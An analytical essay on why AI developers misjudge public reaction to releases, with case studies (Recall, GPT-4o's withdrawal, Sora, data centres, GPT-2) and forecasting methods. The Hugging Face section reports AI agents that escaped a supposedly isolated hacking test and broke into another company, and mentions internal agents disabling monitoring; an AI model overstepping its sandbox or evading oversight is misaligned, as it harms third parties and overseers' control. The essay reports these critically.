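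Dawes's defence of treating one's own opinion as a sample of one doesn't help a developer much. It works for a Stanford student estimating what other Stanford students think, but an AI engineer is not a fair sample of the people who will use the product, and surveys of those people already exist.

If developers do project their own views onto the public, surveys of experts and the public suggest that they would mostly overestimate how much people want a product, because the two groups differed most over benefits. The UCL answers fit this pattern only in part, since researchers who say that the public worries too much are clearly not projecting their own level of worry. The scored guesses fit it badly. If researchers had been mixing their own forecast of 25% with the public's true figure of 30%, they would have guessed a number between the two, but they guessed 50%.

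The second habit is the curse of knowledge, the difficulty that people who know something have in imagining what it is like not to know it. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named it in a 1989 paper on experiments with company earnings:

1. One group of students studied several companies' past results and forecast their 1980 earnings.
2. A second group saw the same material and also learned what the companies had actually earned in 1980.
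3. The second group then predicted the first group's forecasts, and earned more money the closer they came.

The informed students should have ignored the actual earnings, because the first group had never seen them, but their predictions still leaned towards the real figures. When other students traded on such predictions in an experimental market, where mistakes cost money, the bias shrank by about half.

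In a 1990 doctoral experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap out the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers, who could hear the tune in their heads, expected listeners to name half of the songs. Listeners named three out of 120.

Ring's advertisement could be an example of this. The company's staff knew that camera owners choose whether to respond to a request about a lost dog, and Siminoff said afterwards that the advertisement should have told viewers so. Someone who already knows this may not notice that the advertisement leaves it out. But an outsider can't tell whether the staff overlooked the omission or chose to keep the advertisement short.

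No published experiment seems to have tested AI developers for false consensus or the curse of knowledge. One could test for false consensus in the data Dreksler and colleagues collected, by checking whether researchers whose own forecasts were high also guessed that the public's would be high. A company could test for the curse of knowledge by copying Camerer's design almost exactly. Its engineers would predict what people will think a feature does after seeing the advertisement once, and the company would then ask those people.

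### What politicians get wrong about voters

Nobody has measured on any scale how accurately people at AI companies judge public opinion, but political scientists have measured this for politicians. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) asked 3,765 American state legislators and candidates, in 2012 and 2014, what share of their constituents supported various policies. They compared the answers, which covered nine issues, with estimates from large opinion surveys. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than they were, and Republicans overestimated by more than Democrats. Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues (2024) found the same bias among most of the 866 politicians they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

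Stefaan Walgrave and colleagues (2023) found that elected representatives in four countries were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion, even though politicians meet voters often and their jobs depend on understanding them. An AI company's staff have weaker incentives and probably less contact with the public, so it would be surprising if they did much better.

Projection alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Democrats also thought their voters were more conservative than they were. Broockman and Skovron suggest that it comes partly from who gets in touch, since Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators. Companies also hear from a skewed group of paying customers, enthusiasts on social media, and critics who write articles. The direction of the bias depends on whom a company listens to. Ring relied on the silence of people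 who already owned its cameras. A company that paid attention mainly to hostile journalists could make the opposite mistake and shelve a product that most people would like.

The comparison is imperfect because a legislator needs to know the average opinion of a district, while a developer facing a backlash may need to know about a small and angry fraction of the public. But it suggests that correcting misjudgments of opinion can be cheap. In New Mexico in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters about a spending proposal and sent the results for each district to a random selection of the state's legislators. Those who received them were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

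## Releases that drew a backlash and releases that did not

AI developers have no poll results like those Butler and Nickerson sent to legislators in New Mexico. They mostly learn how people will behave by releasing a product, so past releases are the main evidence of errors in predicting behaviour. But companies rarely publish what their staff predicted, so for each release it matters whether anyone has found a warning from inside the company.

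### Microsoft's Recall

Recall, a Windows feature, regularly takes snapshots of a computer's screen. AI running on the computer makes the snapshots searchable, so people can find a web page or slide they half remember. Microsoft announced Recall on May 20, 2024, and planned to ship it on June 18 with Copilot+ PCs, a new line of computers.

Microsoft's *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) compared the feature to a "photographic memory". Some people in the company's early internal tests loved how easily they could find things again. Others stopped Recall from recording Teams calls and other communication apps, or deleted their snapshots. Microsoft therefore knew that some testers did not want everything recorded, but it still planned to switch Recall on by default.

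Before Recall reached customers, security researchers found that someone without administrator rights could read any user's screenshots on a PC, and that Recall did little to remove sensitive information, according to *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*. On June 7 Microsoft made the feature opt-in, added encryption and required people to prove their identity before searching their snapshots. CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* links the changes to the experts' criticism, while Microsoft credited customer feedback.

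Six days later, Microsoft dropped Recall from the launch and moved it to the Windows Insider Program, whose volunteers test unfinished software. They got it that November as an optional feature that required disk encryption, according to Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers*. Other owners of the new PCs got it in April 2025, so the clearest consequence was a ten-month delay.

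Recall had two features that alarm people. It monitored users' private lives, which respondents to the German scenario survey rated among the riskiest uses, and it did so unless users opted out. But the most damaging criticism came from specialists and concerned a real security flaw, so Recall is a poor example of the public fearing a technology because it understands it less well than experts do.

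No internal warning about Recall has become public. But Microsoft had declared security its top priority on May 3, 17 days before it unveiled the feature. It also said that it typically gets feedback from volunteers in its Windows Insider program before a wide release, a step its original plan for Recall skipped.

### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, people protested at losing models they already had. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes the company's release notes, which announced the retirement of several older models at once, including GPT-4o.

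OpenAI evidently expected people to welcome a better model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that Altman told users GPT-5 surpassed its predecessors in every respect, and many of them disagreed. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Altman admitted OpenAI had underestimated users' feelings, but added that GPT-5 "performs better in most ways".

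Some users had lost a model they relied on for work, and others had lost one they treated as a companion. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Several people announced they had cancelled their subscriptions, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how many did.

Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, raised their limit on GPT-5's slower reasoning mode to 3,000 messages a week and promised to show which model was answering. Turley told Heath that removing GPT-4o was "a miss" and said OpenAI would no longer drop old models without notice. Altman said OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*).

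Dread explains little of the reaction to GPT-5, since few people feared it would kill anyone. People were alarmed that OpenAI made the change without asking or warning them. A developer who scored the release on dread and unknown risk would have seen no problem.

There were at least some general warnings. Altman said that OpenAI had tracked users' attachment to its models for about a year. In April 2025 the company had released, and quickly withdrawn, an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. It later admitted that some expert testers had felt the updated model was slightly off, but that it had gone ahead because users who tried the update liked it. This internal warning concerned the model's manner, not its removal. A public sign came on August 2, five days before the launch, when about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that OpenAI's rival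 Anthropic had shut down.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would again retire GPT-4o, this time on February 13. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that at about 100,000 people. The true number could be several times higher, because the estimate assumes 100 million daily users and ChatGPT already had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Users protested again, sending thousands of messages during Altman's appearance on a live podcast.

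This time OpenAI planned to go ahead despite the protest. It had seen the same protest six months earlier, so it can hardly have misjudged how people would react. It had also given notice and let users choose a warmer tone in its newer models.

### Sora

OpenAI's Sora app, which launched in autumn 2025, let people make short videos from typed descriptions and share them. Users could include a living person's face only if that person had opted in by uploading their likeness, but they could include copyrighted characters unless the owners had opted out.

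OpenAI knew that studios might object. Before the launch, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was telling Hollywood studios and agencies that they had to opt out, according to a TechCrunch article that Currier (2025) reproduces. A few days after the launch, Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that the company had "of course spent a lot of time discussing this". He said that the number of videos each person made had exceeded the company's expectations.

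Clips of characters from *South Park*, *Rick and Morty* and other shows soon filled the Sora app. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, predicted "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits" in CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). Some users made clips in which cartoon characters attacked OpenAI's copyright policy.

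Altman then promised rights holders a share of revenue and control closer to the opt-in rule for faces. Later, after complaints from families' estates and an actors' union, OpenAI restricted videos of public figures. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) names three of these figures, Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers. All three are dead, so they could not opt in or complain, and OpenAI's rule for living people did not settle who should speak for them.

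The damage from the backlash is hard to separate from the app's other troubles. People had lost interest in Sora by the time OpenAI closed it in March 2026. Downloads had fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), and in The Decoder's view OpenAI had several reasons for closing the app. The complaints also led to talks with content owners, which eventually produced a deal for Disney to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal ended when the app closed, before any money had changed hands.

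Sora caused alarm because it used people's work and faces without permission, and many people also thought it unfair that OpenAI would profit. No memo or leaked message shows staff warning against the opt-out rule, but Altman's account shows that they discussed it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The incident was not a product release, but it shows how people react when a capability escapes its developer's control.

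According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), OpenAI had deliberately lowered the models' guardrails for the test and believed that the test environment was isolated. OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented". Three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies wanted more details, while Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company was still investigating. OpenAI and two research firms published technical reports on August 26, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

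Officials reacted more strongly. Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show such tests were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their announcement describes the incident as the release of an experimental model, which doesn't match OpenAI's account of a test. All fifteen are Republicans, but California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, also took action, suing OpenAI in November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he wants a judge to declare the company a public nuisance, order it to change its practices and make it give up any profits from risky practices.

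Some evidence on ordinary people's reactions comes from July and August, when the message-testing firm Engagious played arguments about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a story that begins with jobs, privacy and harm to children, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ends with catastrophe. That story worked with all four groups. But focus groups are not a probability sample, and the firm was looking for persuasive messages, not measuring how worried people already were.

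The break-in involved both autonomy and a loss of control. It injured nobody, but like the accident at Three Mile Island, it could have a high signal value. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. That may be true, but it would not reassure someone worried about AI in general.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these claims. Some of Bonta's evidence dates from after the break-in, such as OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring. This later evidence can support the claim that OpenAI's safeguards are weak, but it can't show what OpenAI knew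 in July.

### Opposition to data centres

Even without a vote on chatbots, people can oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI models. Most of the Americans in the Quinnipiac poll opposed having an AI data centre in their community.

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause construction of large data centres. For up to a year, Governor Kathy Hochul's order stops the state from issuing environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more. WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* lists protecting households from paying for new power lines among the order's aims. Hochul also wants to repeal the sales tax exemptions for large data centres.

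New York has hardly any data centres, according to Izaguirre's *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first* (2026). But by May 2026 developers had requested nearly 12 gigawatts of power there, more than 8 of them in 2025 alone, according to the law firm Linklaters. Twelve gigawatts would supply 240 data centres of the smallest size that the order covers. New Yorkers were therefore responding to planned data centres rather than ones they had lived beside.

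The cost to developers is larger than in the other cases. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the halted projects at $10 billion, though some may go ahead after the pause. *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York* (Hughes and Chayes, 2026) reports warnings from business groups that the state's economy could suffer too. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026) describes the order as part of a growing backlash. Linklaters counts more than 300 bills on data centres.

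Companies have made concessions. In January 2026 Microsoft promised that its data centres would not raise residents' electricity bills and that it would stop asking for local property tax cuts. By August, companies were offering job guarantees, investment in clean water and other local benefits. *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on AI's poor reputation, cites a Wall Street Journal report for this and also mentions $50,000 bonuses for teachers in a Louisiana parish where Meta is building a data centre.

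Dated forecasts of local opposition from any of these companies are hard to find. According to the same article, some people in the industry had assumed that the public would accept AI once everyone used it, and the reaction surprised them. If so, they misjudged how people would behave, and perhaps also what people thought. The article also describes one clear warning from outside the industry, a memo in which the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee told leading AI companies that data centres were hurting its chances in Ohio.

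The investor Mark Cuban argues instead that the fight "has nothing to do with data centers", which he says have become a proxy for hatred of AI and of the wealth it concentrates (Wilkins, 2026, *AI Zillionaires Are Starting to Get Scared as the Public Turns Against Them*). The Quinnipiac opponents mostly gave practical reasons, above all electricity costs. Cuban could still be partly right, since people may give the reason that sounds most respectable to a planning board. If bills are the problem, Microsoft's promise should calm people who believe it, but if Cuban is right, it will make little difference.

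### When developers expected too much trouble, or too little interest

Developers also overestimate the trouble a release will cause. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

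OpenAI may have been too cautious. Two researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had published their own copy of the full model in August without obvious harm. In a survey by OpenAI's partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, so holding back the full model once that version was out protected people from very little. But OpenAI was forecasting misuse, not public anger, and it published its internal warnings as its reason for the delay. The anger came from AI researchers, who accused OpenAI of secrecy and of exaggerating its model's power to get attention.

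OpenAI made the opposite mistake when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It presented ChatGPT as a free research preview, and the highest staff bet on the number of first-week users was a tenth of the number it gained in five days. The company had not planned for that demand. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Turley recalled that "we were taking the product down all the time" and needed to start charging. He posted a form with four standard pricing questions on Discord, and the company settled on $20 a month.

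ChatGPT also met some opposition. New York City's schools blocked it in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. Italy's data protection authority stopped the service at the end of March and let it return four weeks later. These restrictions were a mild backlash. There is no record of what OpenAI expected from schools or regulators, so the only error that can be documented is about how many people would use ChatGPT.

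### Two quiet releases

Alarming features don't reliably cause a backlash. In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. The setting was on by default for many paying users, though they could turn it off. Like Recall, it built a record of someone's life without asking each time, and the record could include health worries and family quarrels. A few writers complained that ChatGPT was keeping a dossier on them, but OpenAI didn't withdraw the feature.

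In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and fill in forms on its own computer. The company treated the product as "high" risk in biology and chemistry, meaning that it might help a novice cause severe biological harm, although there was no definitive evidence that it could. OpenAI published this warning itself, but hardly anyone outside the field protested. Three weeks later, the company faced a backlash from users when it removed GPT-4o.

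Public concern about AI can't explain the difference, because Pew's measure of it hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. A likelier explanation is that people had to choose to use the agent, and had already given ChatGPT the conversations it now remembered. Neither release took anything away from its users or used the property of people who hadn't signed up. Recall also started with files that people already had, but it made a new record of everything on the screen, and critics could demonstrate its security flaw.

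A release that draws little criticism at launch can still draw it later. The parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI in August 2025 and listed ChatGPT's memory among the features they said encouraged dependence.

### The cases compared

The "expected" column gives the developer's own statements where they exist, and otherwise what its plans imply.

| Case | Developer expected | Public or official reaction | Reversal or cost | Alarming features | Internal warnings |
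|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 2024 | People would want it on by default | Researchers exposed security flaws | Opt-in; ten-month delay | Surveillance, no consent | None public |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Users would prefer GPT-5 | Protests, some cancellations | Model returned within days | Change without warning | OpenAI was tracking attachment |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Few users still needed it | Protests | None announced | Loss of a companion | The earlier protest |
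| Sora, 2025 | Some objections; less use per person | Complaints from studios, estates and a union | Opt-out rule dropped; limits on public figures | No consent, unfair profit | OpenAI discussed the issue beforehand |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | The test would stay isolated | Demands from 15 states; California's lawsuit | Undecided | Autonomy, loss of control | Alleged, not proven |
| Data centres, 2026 | Use of AI would bring acceptance | New York's pause; more than 300 bills | Halted projects; local concessions | Involuntary, unfair | None public |
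| GPT-2, 2019 | Serious misuse | Little misuse; criticism from researchers | Nine-month delay | Mass deception | Published by OpenAI |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | At most 100,000 users in a week | A million in five days; brief bans | Overloaded service | Cheating, use of personal data | None public |
| ChatGPT's memory, 2025 | A more useful assistant | Little | None at launch | Record of private life | None public |
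| ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Possible misuse in biology | Little | None | Autonomy, catastrophe | Published by OpenAI |

Most of the cases that went badly involved some lack of consent, which agrees with the experiments, where consent had one of the clearest effects. But the table can't test the idea properly, because it is easy to find a lack of consent once people have objected to a release, and users did not consent in advance to ChatGPT's memory either.

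### Remembered cases and accepted risks

People remember these releases because they caused trouble. Releases that caused none are hard to find because journalists rarely write about them, and the two described above were also chosen in hindsight. Ten cases can show that developers sometimes misjudge the public, and how, but not how often. Estimating that requires a list of releases drawn up before anyone knows how the public will react.

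A better list would not so easily answer the other objection, which is that a developer may foresee a backlash exactly and decide that the release is worth it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would gain $50 million more from an opt-out rule than from an opt-in one. If a backlash would cost $30 million, the opt-out rule pays even when a backlash is certain. If it would cost $200 million, the rule pays only when the chance of a backlash is below 25%. A company that puts the chance at 10% and one that puts it at 20% will both go ahead, and if a backlash comes, outsiders will see the same release, protest and apology in both cases.

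The example also suggests why software companies might put little effort into predicting public reactions. When a company can reverse a decision in a few days at little cost, a better forecast would rarely change what it does. Altman described something close to this policy when he promised that OpenAI would make "some missteps" with Sora and fix them quickly. But a company can't undo a half-built data centre as quickly, so misjudging how the neighbours will react is expensive.

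One way to tell a mistake from an accepted risk is to ask whether the developer could easily have avoided the trouble. OpenAI could have announced GPT-4o's withdrawal in advance or kept the model for paying users, and it did both once people complained. A company that had foreseen the protest would probably have done so from the start, so the August withdrawal is the best candidate for a real error about users' behaviour. The error was narrow, however. Futurism's *What Obsession?* quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT describing users as polarised between the two models, a split that an average rating would have hidden. The February retirement looks like an accepted risk, since the company knew what was coming and had reduced the harm where it could.

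By the same test, Sora was probably an accepted risk. An opt-in rule would have avoided the complaints, but it would also have left the app without the famous characters that helped make it popular. OpenAI had also told the studios about its opt-out rule beforehand. It may have underestimated how quickly the complaints would come, but there is no forecast to check this against.

With Recall, Microsoft could reasonably have accepted some complaints about privacy in return for more people using the feature. But it had no reason to accept a security flaw that researchers could find and publicise within weeks, so at least that part was a mistake. Microsoft misjudged the product and how closely specialists would examine it more than it misjudged public opinion.

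Companies' statements are a poor guide to whether they foresaw a harm, partly for a legal reason. A company that foresaw a harm and went ahead is easier to sue than one that was surprised. California's case rests on the claim that OpenAI's accident was foreseeable. In a suit over ChatGPT, Florida's attorney general goes further and alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Executives who face suits like these have a motive to claim they were surprised, even if they weren't.

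The same lawsuits could produce better evidence. The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its documents and communications about the break-in, and such records can become public in a trial. They might show what OpenAI's staff expected before July, though probably more about the test's security than about the public's reaction.

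## Predicting a backlash before release

A developer planning a release for next month needs a forecast now and can't wait for court records, which may take years to appear. Studies of how well experts forecast people's opinions and behavior have had mixed results.

### How well experts forecast people

In *Perceived risk*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1981), who founded the psychometric studies, used their findings to forecast the public's response to nuclear power. They expected the opposition to last, though they thought a serious electricity shortage could make people more tolerant. Slovic and colleagues had argued a year earlier that critics and experts might disagree for a long time, because nobody could measure the risk of a rare accident precisely and people interpret new evidence in line with what they already believe. Three Mile Island, for example, convinced some people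 that a catastrophic meltdown was possible and others that the safety systems worked.

Events since then broadly fit the forecast. American utilities ordered no new reactors for about 30 years after 1978, though high costs were probably as much to blame as protest. In August 2022, when Germany was short of Russian gas, about four in five Germans polled wanted the last reactors to run past their planned closing date. But "a long time" has no date or probability, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

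*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a stricter test. In May 2020, 86 teams of social scientists received 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including support for each main party, political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias. Each team chose which measures to forecast and made monthly forecasts for a year. In November, 120 teams made six-month forecasts with newer data. The organisers compared the forecasts with those from three simple methods: the historical average, a straight line through past data, and a random walk, which roughly assumes that next month will look like this one.

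The scientists beat all three methods on one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. In the first tournament, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public on eight measures. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. Teams did better if they used past data, kept their models simple or had published research on the subject.

The pandemic made 2020 an unusually hard year to forecast, and the scientists often underestimated how much things would change. But developers most need a forecast when large changes are coming. Suppose someone had predicted every year that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI, as measured by Pew, would not change. The prediction would have been off by 14 points in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's launch, but by only 1 point in 2022, 2024 and 2025 and 2 points in 2026.

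Experiments are easier to forecast, because the forecaster knows exactly what people will see. *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018) describes an experiment in which nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes. The instructions came in 18 versions that differed in essentially one paragraph. Some offered a bonus, and others tried to motivate people without money, for example by comparing them with other workers. The researchers told 208 academics the results of three versions and asked them to predict the other 15.

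The academics' average forecast correlated with the results at 0.77. It was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics because their errors partly cancelled out. Averaging only five forecasts helped a lot. Citations, seniority and field made no difference to accuracy. Students and online workers were worse at predicting how many times people would press the keys, but just as good at ranking the versions. When DellaVigna and Pope averaged each group's forecasts, the online workers' ranking correlated with the true order at 0.95 and the academics' at 0.83.

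A developer choosing between four versions of a feature could ask a few dozen ordinary people to rank them by how much others will dislike them, then average the rankings. The average would not show whether the worst version will cause a protest or just some grumbling. Pressing keys for small payments is also very different from being angry at a company, and the academics had three real results to start from. A developer's closest equivalent to those results is its record of past releases.

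### Counting the releases that went well

In a hypothetical example, a developer has made 40 releases, and 4 of them drew a backlash. Of those 4, 3 used personal data without consent, as did 6 of the other 36.

| | Backlash | No backlash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used personal data without consent | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Did not | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Total | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The company is now planning a release that uses personal data without consent. Of the 9 releases that have done so, 3 drew a backlash, a rate of 33%. Somebody who looks only at the failures may put the new release's chance of a backlash at 75%, because 3 of the 4 failures involved this feature.

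The feature still matters a great deal, because only 1 of the 31 releases without it (about 3%) drew a backlash. But the 33% rate comes from only nine releases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 70%.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose a backlash costs $30 million, and asking for consent would cost $15 million in lost users while lowering the chance of a backlash to 3%. With the correct figure of 33%, asking for consent saves about $9 million on average, which is less than it costs. With the mistaken 75%, it seems to save more than $21 million. (The company may have other reasons to ask for consent, including the law.)

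A developer drawing up such a list has to include the releases that nobody remembers and decide beforehand what counts as a backlash. Whoever records each release's features should not know whether it caused a backlash.

### Small harms with large consequences

The example treats every backlash as equally damaging. But a backlash can be far more damaging than the harm that triggered it if the event has a high signal value, meaning that people see it as a warning of further harm.

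In another example with invented numbers, two possible faults each have a 1% chance of happening. The first is a billing error that overcharges customers by $2 million. People understand billing errors, so the developer refunds the money and the matter ends. The second is an AI agent that gets out of its test environment and does $200,000 of damage to another company. Regulators suspect that the developer can't control its agents and suspend the product, which costs the developer $60 million.

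| Fault | Direct harm | Cost of the response | Expected cost, direct harm only | Expected cost, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing error | $2 million | None | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Escaped agent | $0.2 million | $60 million | $2,000 | $602,000 |

The escaped agent is a tenth as important as the billing error if we count only direct harm, but 30 times as important if we also count the response.

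The cost of the response is hard to estimate, but a developer could ask a sample of people how far they would see each possible accident as a warning of worse to come, adapting a question that Slovic's team put to students. AI scores high on unknown risk, which is a reason to expect high ratings. A developer also can't judge the full danger from its own records, because the accident may happen at a rival, as Three Mile Island did for most reactor operators in 1979.

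Small risks also add up over many releases. Slovic and colleagues made this point about seat belts. About one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a death, so wearing a belt on any one trip seems hardly worth the trouble, but over some 40,000 trips in a lifetime the chance of dying is about 1%. In a pilot study, people who considered the lifetime figure favoured wearing belts more. Similarly, if each of 40 releases has a 1% chance of a serious incident, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%.

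### Surveys and trial releases

A survey of a probability sample is the best way to avoid misjudging public opinion, but it has limits too. Gottfried and colleagues got answers from 5,119 of the 5,854 panel members they invited to Pew's February 2026 survey on AI, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. However, the response rate was only 3% once they counted everyone who had refused to join the panel or had left it. Weighting corrects for differences in age or education between those who answered and those who didn't, but it may not correct for a difference in how much they trust companies.

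Opt-in online polls, the cheaper alternative, are getting riskier because language models make fraud easier. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) found that removing people who answer without trying generally improves the data, but that no single method does it reliably. The Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five bot accounts, each taking 200 surveys a day at $1 a survey, could earn $30,000 a month. On Pew's own panel, which people can't join at will, the same person would earn about $22.

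Surveys can also ask people to predict their own reactions. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports Pew's results for seven situations where people learn that AI was involved in something, such as a painting or a news article. The answers leaned negative in all seven, but many people took neither side. Those people are the main uncertainty for a forecaster, since their opinion may depend on how they first hear about the product.

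A trial release measures behaviour. OpenAI could have removed GPT-4o from a random 1% of paying users for two weeks in the summer of 2025 and counted the cancellations. Random selection matters because people who volunteer to test unfinished software probably like new things more than other customers do.

Trials are poor at detecting rare reactions. If nobody in a trial of n people reacts badly, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For a trial of 10,000 people, that is 0.03%, or up to 210,000 people for a product with 700 million users.

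A trial also includes only users, so it would not have shown OpenAI how film studios would react to Sora. A company cannot build a data centre temporarily to test whether local residents object.

### Outside panels and forecasting questions

A company can only test an objection that somebody has thought of. An experiment about why cars won't start suggests that insiders are bad at noticing what is missing from a list. Slovic and colleagues describe how people estimated how often each cause on a chart was to blame. The full chart had six causes, plus "all other problems". Some people saw a version that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief, so they should have counted those under "other".

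| Group | Share that belonged under "other" | Share they put there |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Professional mechanics | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average and still put less than half of the right share there. Experts can also be badly overconfident about quantities. Seven well-known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, each giving a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as reliable as the engineers thought, and their errors independent, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

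An outside panel can identify objections missing from a company's internal list, provided that the company doesn't show it the list first. The panel should include people who would never buy the product and critics who can write the most hostile accurate description of it. The company can then show that description and its own to a probability sample to estimate how many people would object, since the panel's discussion can only identify possible objections.

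Forecasting questions turn vague worries into predictions that someone can score. A useful question has a date and a clear outcome, such as whether the company will change the feature's default setting within 60 days of launch because of complaints. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions, so lower is better. In the example above, 3 of the 9 releases with the risky feature drew a backlash. A forecaster who studied only the failures and said 75% for each release would score 0.40, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Saying 33% would score 0.22.

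Averaging many forecasts, as DellaVigna and Pope did, reduces individual errors but not an error that everyone shares. Every guess in the ChatGPT betting pool was far too low, so averaging them would not have helped. This is a reason to include people from outside the company. Scoring each person's forecasts also helps, since DellaVigna and Pope found that accuracy on one prediction was a good guide to accuracy on the others, especially among non-experts.

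Companies may avoid asking their staff what could go wrong and recording the answers, because they fear having to hand over damaging records in a lawsuit.

### Simulated respondents

Some firms now offer a cheap substitute for surveys, in which a language model is given a description of a person and answers questions as that person would. The method is tempting to developers with an unreleased product because nobody outside the company has to hear about the product.

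AI-simulated polls are most accurate on familiar questions, where they are least needed. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, compared simulated answers with real polls. The simulation came within 2.1 points on approval of President Trump and 1.8 points on which party people would vote for, but it was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models didn't help. The report comes from Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. But the pattern makes sense, since models are trained on text about thousands of polls on presidents, while pollsters have not asked much about any new AI capability.

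Pew, which has less commercial interest in the result, reached a similar conclusion. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that simulated surveys estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. According to the same project's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, simulated respondents also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

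Simulated survey answers can be accurate overall but wrong for particular groups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* describes an earlier test in which simulated answers to common political questions came within 4 points overall, but missed by 10 points on average for subgroups and by up to 30 for the smallest. These errors matter because a backlash often starts in a small group, such as the users who had grown attached to GPT-4o.

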